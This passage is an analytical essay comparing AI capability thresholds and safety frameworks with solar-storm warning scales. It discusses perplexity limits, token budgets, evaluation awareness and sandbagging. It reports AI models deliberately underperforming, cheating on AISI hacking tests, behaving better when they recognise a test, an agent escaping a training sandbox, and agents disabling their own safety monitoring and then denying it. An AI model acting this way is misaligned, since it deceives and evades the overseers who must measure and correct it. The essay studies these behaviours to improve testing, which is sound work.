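| Riley and Love, 2017 | Lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% | 330 years |
| Moriña and colleagues, 2019 | | | 0.46–1.88% | 530–2,200 years |

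(The formula above converts between the chances and the return periods where a paper gives only one of them.)

The famous 12 per cent is at the top of the range, and the lowest estimate is about 25 times smaller. The choice of curve explains only part of this difference. The 2015 and 2017 papers share two authors and both fitted lognormal curves, but their results differ by a factor of more than three. Riley and Love warn that the estimate also depends on how researchers define an extreme storm, how they fit the curve and which years of data they use.

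A warning scale can tolerate this much uncertainty. NOAA could define a G6 by a value of Hpo without knowing how often it occurs, and print a range in the frequency column. The users with most at stake would probably prepare whether the true frequency was at the low or high end of that range. But they can't treat 12 per cent as though forecasters had checked it, because a decade without such a storm would barely help to tell it apart from 1 per cent.

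All these estimates also assume that the process generating the storms doesn't change. This is roughly true of the Sun, though its activity rises and falls over the 11-year cycle and drifts over longer periods. Riley and Love concluded that their figures may be upper limits if the Sun is entering a quieter period. Such a drift might halve or double the odds of an extreme storm. AI capabilities could change much more, perhaps growing several-fold within a year, because engineers are working to improve them.

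### What lies above Critical?

Critical is the highest grade in OpenAI's framework and, like G5, it has no upper limit. OpenAI's example for AI self-improvement is a generation's progress in four weeks, but a model that managed it in four days would also be Critical. In biology, according to the framework, a new threat of the kind Critical describes could cause millions of deaths, while "severe harm" begins at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. A single grade therefore has to cover harms that may differ a thousandfold.

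The response to Critical was also unfinished, since the framework required a halt until OpenAI had worked out suitable safeguards. This rule is defensible for a danger nobody has encountered, because it makes stopping the default, but it lets OpenAI end the halt by deciding what the safeguards should be. In August 2026 the company had to work this out when it already had a possibly Critical model, Astra, and it released the model less than four weeks after the first warning.

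Once the safeguards exist, Critical becomes a grade at which work continues under tighter rules, and the framework has no grade left that means "stop". If a later model were much more dangerous than Astra, its cyber grade would still be Critical, and the people deciding whether to pause would have to argue the case from the beginning. OpenAI has since paused without a new grade, but it did so in response to an incident, and a warning scale is supposed to work before one happens. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

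OpenAI could add a grade above Critical, but it would have trouble estimating how likely a model is to cause harm at that level. The storm of 1859 was a larger version of storms that happen every few years, so Riley can reasonably extend a curve from the smaller storms to that one. OpenAI defines Critical as a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". If that definition is right, there are no smaller events of the same kind to count.

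### A rate that keeps changing

The return-period formula also fails when the rate is rising. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 per cent this year. The chance over the next ten years is about 1 per cent if the annual chance stays the same, but about 72 per cent if it doubles every year. The absence of a catastrophe so far would be consistent with either case.

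Nobody knows how the risk is changing, but there is some evidence on how fast the models are. It comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Developers score the result by its loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

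A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower is better for both measures. Loss is also called log-perplexity, the name OpenAI used when it published figures in November 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of them: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics.

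In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of OpenAI's models for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, placing the bend where it best matched the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a company two years and nine months on the old trend and less than five months on the new one. A forecaster who extrapolated from three years of steady data at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

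The size of the break is open to dispute. The steep line is based on less than a year of models from a single company, measured on that company's own code. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the accumulated improvements arrived together in about March 2026. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up and shouldn't continue. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages only about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the old rate, when spread over the three and a half years between GPT-4's release and the mathematics results of September 2026.

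There may also be a measurement problem. Another Mowshowitz post, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz nevertheless doubts that an artefact explains the curve. METR has since looked into why loss shows a break while two broader indices of capability do not. It tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

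So it would be a mistake to conclude that AI became dangerous seven times faster after February. But we still can't assign a return period, because even gw's explanation implies that the rate of progress depends on when a company solves its engineering problems, and outsiders couldn't have predicted that from the earlier trend.

### OpenAI's proposal for an open-ended yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in support of a proposal for shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the other techniques mainly harness it. If so, developers could use perplexity to compare models and to set the standards. They would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring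 AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies adopt a series of such limits, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin reports that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not give a value for the first limit, or say who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

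Perplexity is an attractive remedy for saturation because a better model can nearly always predict text slightly better, whereas a test with 100 questions is useless once models answer all of them correctly. Using perplexity also doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. And a company can forecast a planned model's loss before training it, so a limit could take effect earlier than one based on tests of the finished model.

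A perplexity scale isn't quite open-ended, however. Even a perfect model couldn't predict all text, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach the floor, the differences in their loss will shrink. Perplexity would therefore saturate gradually, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas Kp stops abruptly at 9. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges the unknown floor as one of four difficulties.

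A harder problem is that perplexity can rank models but can't show where the danger begins, because nobody knows which capabilities come with a given loss. When a storm goes beyond 9 on Hpo, engineers at least know that the magnetic field is more disturbed than before, and they understand how a disturbed field drives currents through a grid. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the curve.

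The numbers are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. The loss per token is 0.80 if one company divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, and 0.67 if the other divides it into 1,500. The second figure is already past the range that Pachocki expects to bring new capabilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage would remove this difference. The companies would still have to use the same test passages and keep them out of training, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could arrange fairly easily.

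### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' curves can be compared only by shape, not by height, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units.

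Kaplan's main objection is that loss covers only the first stage of training, pretraining. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want. A large share of recent progress has come from this stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

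A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as equally advanced. The S-scale has a similar fault, since it uses a count of slow protons to stand in for fast ones. Larsen and colleagues think further reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still more capable systems without exceeding the limit.

A limit might also make things worse. If companies aren't allowed to improve pretraining, they have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan points out has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, or progress discovered but not yet used. A company that later broke the agreement could catch up very quickly, and so could a thief who stole the methods.

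Developers could also game a limit based on loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a model that gives zero probability to a single token that does occur has an infinite loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would look incapable and comply with any limit. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss subtler ones, and might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick at all.

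Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Kaplan has some interest in resisting a limit that OpenAI designed. But the case of GPT-4o and o3 independently supports his main objection, and Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan and Pachocki disagree mostly about how much to rely on perplexity. It looks useful as one of several limits. A model that stayed above the agreed loss would still have to pass tests of what it could do after reinforcement learning.

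Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal despite finding most of these faults. In the simple version they analyse, companies would train no model with a lower perplexity than today's for at least a few months. The top of the scale would then mark the limit of what people have experience with. People could agree that a model at 0.68 is beyond anything they have learned to monitor, even if they didn't know what it can do or how likely it is to cause a disaster. Solar physicists have to extrapolate because they can't stop the Sun from producing storms stronger than those they have measured. AI developers could avoid extrapolating if they were willing to accept the drawbacks of waiting and could trust one another to do the same.

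## What changes when AI systems or their misusers react to the test

A solar storm's plasma cloud will arrive with the same speed and magnetic field whether or not NOAA moves a threshold or issues a G5 watch, so a forecaster's past hit rate is a reasonable guide to the next storm. People who test AI models can't rely on past results in the same way, because a model may recognise that a task is a test and perform differently, and a criminal who reads that a model has reached "High" may change plans.

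Many low scores result from weak elicitation, a failure by the testers to bring out the model's full ability. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can produce the same score. More thorough testing corrects weak elicitation but may do nothing about sandbagging. Evaluation awareness is different from sandbagging, since a model may recognise a test and still perform to its full ability.

### Tests that stop too early

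An AI agent works through a task by producing tokens, and testers normally cap the number it can use. An agent that hits the cap fails, even if it was about to succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much the cap matters. The researchers ran six models on benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual limits, and let a model submit up to 999 answers. They also used AISI's results on two sets of hacking tasks, with caps of 50 and 100 million tokens. They deliberately kept their methods simple, so a determined tester could probably get better results from the same models.

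Token budgets had a large effect on hacking results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 per cent of the institute's shorter tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed the 32-step simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. A company whose threshold was an eight-hour hacking task would have cleared these models under the lower cap and flagged them under the higher one.

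A token cap can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of large budgets. Over about a year of releases, the trend in time horizons was roughly 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

More computing doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. In the hacking tests, models received feedback on whether they had succeeded. This is fairly realistic for cyber risk, because an intruder can usually see whether an attack worked, but it is probably less realistic for biology, where someone may not learn for weeks that an experiment failed.

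Safeguards can lower a score too. When outsiders tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked some of their prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these prompts in Anthropic's own apps, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Through the API, the tester got a refusal and could either retry with the older model or mark the task as failed. A careless tester could therefore have measured the filter or the older model instead of Fable 5. Developers can avoid this by testing a version without the usual safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports such a test, in which a "helpful-only" variant planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign.

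It is hard to say when testers have done enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that testers match the effort of a motivated bad actor, but concedes that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort remains an open question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that testers should scale their effort to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. The review mostly approves of the rule, but points out that the developer doesn't specify those resources. Unless it does, outsiders can't check whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

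### Models that can tell a test from real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The area under the ROC curve (guessing would score 0.5) ranged from 0.76 for the weakest models to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. NOAA's forecasters scored 0.87 for X-class flares, so the best models distinguish tests from real use about as well as professionals distinguish days with X-class flares from days without them. For each of the three companies whose models the study compared over time, the newest model did best.

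The small differences between models are less reliable. Every model judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use, so the choice of sample can change the ranking. Using questions that suited one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, an assumption nobody has tested. More importantly, they measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would think about this unprompted or act on it.

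Anthropic has looked for unprompted awareness of being tested with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting a transcript only if the internal evidence connected the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. By this measure the share was 43 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

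cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these percentages don't reveal whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious gap. If a model was slightly more polite in 43 per cent of the transcripts, the finding hardly matters, but if it held back from something harmful in a tenth of them, the rest of the safety assessment is in doubt. There is also some reassuring evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much more spoken awareness of tests than in earlier models, but "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

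In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the main result comes from one artificial task. If the effect were general, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating about fivefold.

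Most capability thresholds, though, concern a model's abilities rather than tendencies such as cheating. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may still show its full ability on a hacking task. Awareness of the test threatens a capability threshold only if it makes the model perform worse on the task.

A model's reaction to the test can also make its score too high. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five leading OpenAI and Anthropic models AISI checked used workarounds or prohibited shortcuts in its hacking tests. A tester who missed this would credit a model with an attack it hadn't really carried out, which leads to a false alarm. AISI also asked the models about their cheating, but this was little help, because they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every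 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, if someone tells them to. A 2025 conference paper by van der Weij and colleagues, cited in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), demonstrated this in frontier models. AISI has found that such instructions sometimes work, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). It is harder to say whether testers would notice.

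*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that AISI ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team trained five models. Two of them performed at least 10 percentage points worse than they could on one or more tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could use the password to confirm that the ability was there. The other three models were benign, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

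A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple statistical detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three benign models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

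The most useful result nevertheless came from training. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so the blue team still struggled to tell which models had been sandbagging. But to apply a capability threshold, a developer only needs the highest score a model can reach, and doesn't have to decide whether the model underperformed on purpose.

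In the contest, the red team trained the bad behaviour directly into its models, which resembles what a malicious developer might do more than what could happen by accident. Such models may be harder to detect than a model that reasons openly about its plan, but their hidden abilities may be easier to restore than those of a model that resists. Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rate because both sandbaggers came from the same base model, the tests had clear right answers, and there was only one blue team. Training on a different task did not restore the hidden ability.

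Psychologists have a method for detecting people who may be faking an impairment. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and will get 15 or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested this method on small language models that had been instructed to underperform. It failed because the models tended to favour answers in particular positions and did not avoid the correct ones, so their scores never fell far enough below chance. A larger model might behave differently, but if it could avoid the correct answers, it could presumably also aim for a score of about 25, which would look like guessing.

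Probes have had mixed results outside the contest too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that how well probes perform varies between models and carries over poorly from one type of deception to another.

This evidence shows that sandbagging is possible and hard to detect, but not that any company has released a model that was hiding a dangerous ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction about gaps in evaluation generally. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judges strong covert capabilities "unlikely" in its models. The danger also depends on who could use the hidden ability. A terrorist would get little use from a model that conceals its knowledge of pathogens from everyone, unless the terrorist could retrain it or knew a password. But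 a model that conceals its skill at sabotage could use that skill itself.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is weaker evidence of safety when some dangerous models can hide their capabilities from the test. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the test is right 90 per cent of the time for dangerous and safe models alike. Then 20 dangerous models and 720 safe ones pass, so the chance that a model which passed is dangerous is 20 ÷ 740, or 2.7 per cent. If half of the dangerous models hide successfully, all 100 of those pass, along with 10 of the other dangerous models, and the chance rises to 110 ÷ 830, or 13.3 per cent.

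| Situation | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no hiding | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Two independent tests, no hiding | 2 | 648 | 0.3% |
| One test, half hide | 110 | 720 | 13.3% |
| Two tests, half hide from both | 101 | 648 | 13.5% |
| Two tests, half hide from the first only; the second catches 60% of dangerous models | 44 | 648 | 6.4% |

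If no model hides, a second test reduces the risk ninefold, because a dangerous model has to pass both by chance. When some dangerous models hide, the second test catches only 9 more of them while wrongly failing 72 safe models, so the share of dangerous models among those that pass rises slightly. If every dangerous model could hide, a pass on one test would leave a 21.7 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, slightly above the 20 per cent before testing.

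The last row is the most useful for designing a test programme. Its second test misses 40 per cent of dangerous models, so it is nominally much less sensitive than the test it replaces, but it cuts the risk by about half because hiding doesn't defeat it. A developer with money for one more test should therefore ask first whether it could fail for the same reason as the previous test, and then how accurate it is.

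These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows what share of models are dangerous or could hide their abilities. The same arithmetic applies when no model is hiding anything. If half of the dangerous models need more than 10 million tokens to complete an attack, and both tests stop at 2.5 million, those models will pass both. Two flare forecasts based on the same faulty satellite would have the same problem. Testers can find an error caused by a low token limit by raising the limit, but a model that recognises tests may go on underperforming at any limit.

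### Misusers adapt after the test is over

Someone who wants an AI model's help with an attack can try several and use the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose ten companies offer a sufficiently capable model, and each has a 95 per cent chance of having sound safeguards. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one company's safeguards are weak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Grading and protecting each model separately can therefore give a misleading impression of safety. This supports a common minimum of the kind that Anterola and colleagues propose. It does not justify a company dropping its own safeguards because a rival has none, since that would give misusers another option.

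Misusers can also improve a model after its developer has graded it. Google DeepMind's paper warns that a technique discovered after release may reveal that the safeguards were too weak. If the model's weights are open, the developer can do little about this because people already have copies. Misusers may not need a new technique, since larger token budgets become affordable as prices fall, as AISI points out. If the price halved every year, someone who can afford 2.5 million tokens today could afford 50 million in a little over four years. In AISI's tests, that increase took a model from 2-hour hacking tasks to 14-hour ones.

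A capability grade goes out of date, whereas a storm rated G4 in 2003 keeps that rating. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds, keeping a conservative safety margin, and testing models with and without their safeguards. A grade would also be more informative if it included a date and a token budget, such as "below High, at 50 million tokens per task, in September 2026". Readers could then see when the grade needed renewing.

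Published grades may also help misusers. A Critical rating can show them which model is worth trying to jailbreak, or to steal if the company hasn't released it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raises a related concern, that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. Withholding such information would conflict with outsiders' need to check a developer's forecasts against results. NOAA doesn't face this conflict because nobody can use its data to make a storm worse.

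A developer can probably warn the public without helping attackers much. A grade by itself reveals little, since companies already advertise how good their models are and anyone can try the released ones. Details of which tools and prompts raised the score are more useful to an attacker, so a developer could publish the grade, the budget and the result, and show those details only to vetted reviewers. If the model is unreleased, the developer should secure its weights before announcing the grade.

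### Testers can adapt too

Testers can react too, by building more realistic tests, training models on the task, looking at evidence other than test scores, or changing their methods between one model and the next. How much this restores the value of a pass depends on whether the new check needs the model's cooperation.

| Check | Does it need the model's cooperation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
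| Reading its answers, or asking it | Yes | Misled the blue team and drew few admissions of cheating |
| Reading its written reasoning | Partly | A model may recognise a test without writing so |
| More realistic tests | Partly | Newer models are better at spotting tests |
| Probing its internal activity | Much less | False alarms, and poor results on new kinds of deception |
| Training it on a correct demonstration | Much less | Someone must be able to supply the demonstration |
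| Watching it do real work | Partly | The evidence arrives after people have started using it |
| Applying safeguards whatever the score | No | Legitimate users bear the burden |

OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour from a simulation built on the company's internal coding traffic. The obvious method is to take a real conversation and have the new model write the last few replies, but Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected judgements after they replaced as many as nine messages. A test made from real conversations may therefore still look slightly wrong, although it should be harder to recognise than an invented one.

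Training on a demonstration is the most promising check for capability thresholds, because in the contest it worked without anyone first detecting the sandbagging. It suits hacking tasks, where a tester can supply a correct solution from a known flaw. But testers should not produce correct demonstrations of a new biological weapon, and they cannot demonstrate work that is beyond any human expert. In those cases they would have to train the model on related tasks instead, and training on other tasks failed in the contest.

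Evidence from everyday work avoids some of these problems. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. It also had ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined test results with a questionnaire and an interview, this time with a researcher. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. To fool this kind of assessment, a model would have to underperform in ordinary work as well as in tests, which would make it less useful and might prompt its developers to retrain it.

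Monitoring AI agents during real work helps only if the monitoring keeps running. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor on a system the agents have no permission to change.

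Pretraining loss could serve as a rough cross-check on test scores, since the developer records it before anyone tests the model for dangerous capabilities. If a new model predicts text much better than the last one but scores no higher on hacking or biology, the testers have a reason to look harder. They shouldn't conclude much more than that, because models with similar losses have differed greatly in ability.

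Hiding capabilities during testing can defeat every measure in the table except safeguards that apply whatever the score, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a frontier model for research. Most of the stronger checks need the model's weights, training records or usage logs, which an outside tester can get only from the developer.

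## What changes when developers grade their own systems

An AI developer has more control over the evidence than an outside tester does. It also sets the threshold, picks the tests, announces the result and bears the cost of any delay that follows. NOAA loses no sales when it issues a G4 watch, and airlines pay for the extra fuel when they reroute flights because of one.

NOAA's forecasters aren't entirely neutral. They overstate the probability of radiation storms, which Bain and colleagues traced to a preference for alerting customers. But researchers could detect this bias because NOAA keeps its old forecasts, and users who know about the bias can lower the probabilities to correct for it.

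An AI developer that counts only its own losses will set its cut-off too high, and so will tend to grade too low. An issuer that takes the blame for every missed event, while other people pay for the precautions, has a reason to grade too high. Developers also have some reason to grade high, because customers and investors take "Critical" as a sign that a model is very powerful. Developers are probably most tempted to grade low where a framework requires expensive safeguards at higher grades.

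### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model inconvenience legitimate users and stop few attackers. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and the last condition ties its safety standard to that of the least careful company in the market. If several developers had such a clause, each could comply by being slightly more careful than the worst.

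OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. In August 2026 it did roughly the opposite and paused part of its own work on Astra. An adjustment would also change the safeguards, not the grade. The clause shows that OpenAI expected commercial pressure, but it is poor evidence that the pressure has distorted any result.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have received 54 per cent overall.

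In the detailed findings, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious decisions like pausing development, and readers often couldn't tell who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk.

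The SaferAI team acknowledges that its scores describe only documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The team gave credit for any commitment, whatever its quality. It also took its criteria from an earlier proposal by its member Siméon Campos and colleagues, so a low score partly measures distance from SaferAI's own ideal. Anthropic also rewrote its framework two months later. The review doesn't show whether any company has graded a model wrongly, but it does suggest that outsiders would struggle to prove it, because a company that has only promised to consider something can hardly be shown to have broken its promise.

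### Two versions of the August report

METR has better evidence, because it has been able to compare what Anthropic published with what the company knew.

The first comparison concerned the Risk Report of February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

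The August report is a harder case because the figure was close to Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed the public message that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the episode, reports that in this version Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

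METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty, which matters a great deal near a threshold. For example, METR's main estimate from benchmark scores, made in the autumn, was that progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is a 95 per cent interval and the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor was above 2 is about 40 per cent. The interval covers only errors in the models' scores, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are give estimates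 from 1.1 to 2.9. A forecaster who saw a 40 per cent chance of a G4 storm would be unlikely to tell a grid operator only that the storm was "not yet G4".

We can't tell whether self-interest caused the omission. A cautious writer might also have left out a claim that the data didn't settle. But the sentence erred in Anthropic's favor, and the public waited almost twelve weeks for METR's correction. By then the company had probably moved on to newer models.

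In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, thought in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Days later, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The share sale may have contributed to this declaration. A company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, so for a few weeks Anthropic had a financial reason to grade itself high.

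### What the redactions protect

METR's findings on acceleration are hard to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see the benchmark scores but not much of the evidence for METR's judgement that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

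Anthropic's main reply is that the redacted details could help other companies go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason for them is reasonable: publishing a document that explains how to use AI to speed up AI research may speed up everyone's research, which people who worry about the pace should want to avoid. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without reading the redacted text.

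In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the text of METR's report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied for the committee the same day, under the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing the material but asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. His request answers the argument about competitors well, because they would learn nothing from a document that stayed with the committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the full report.

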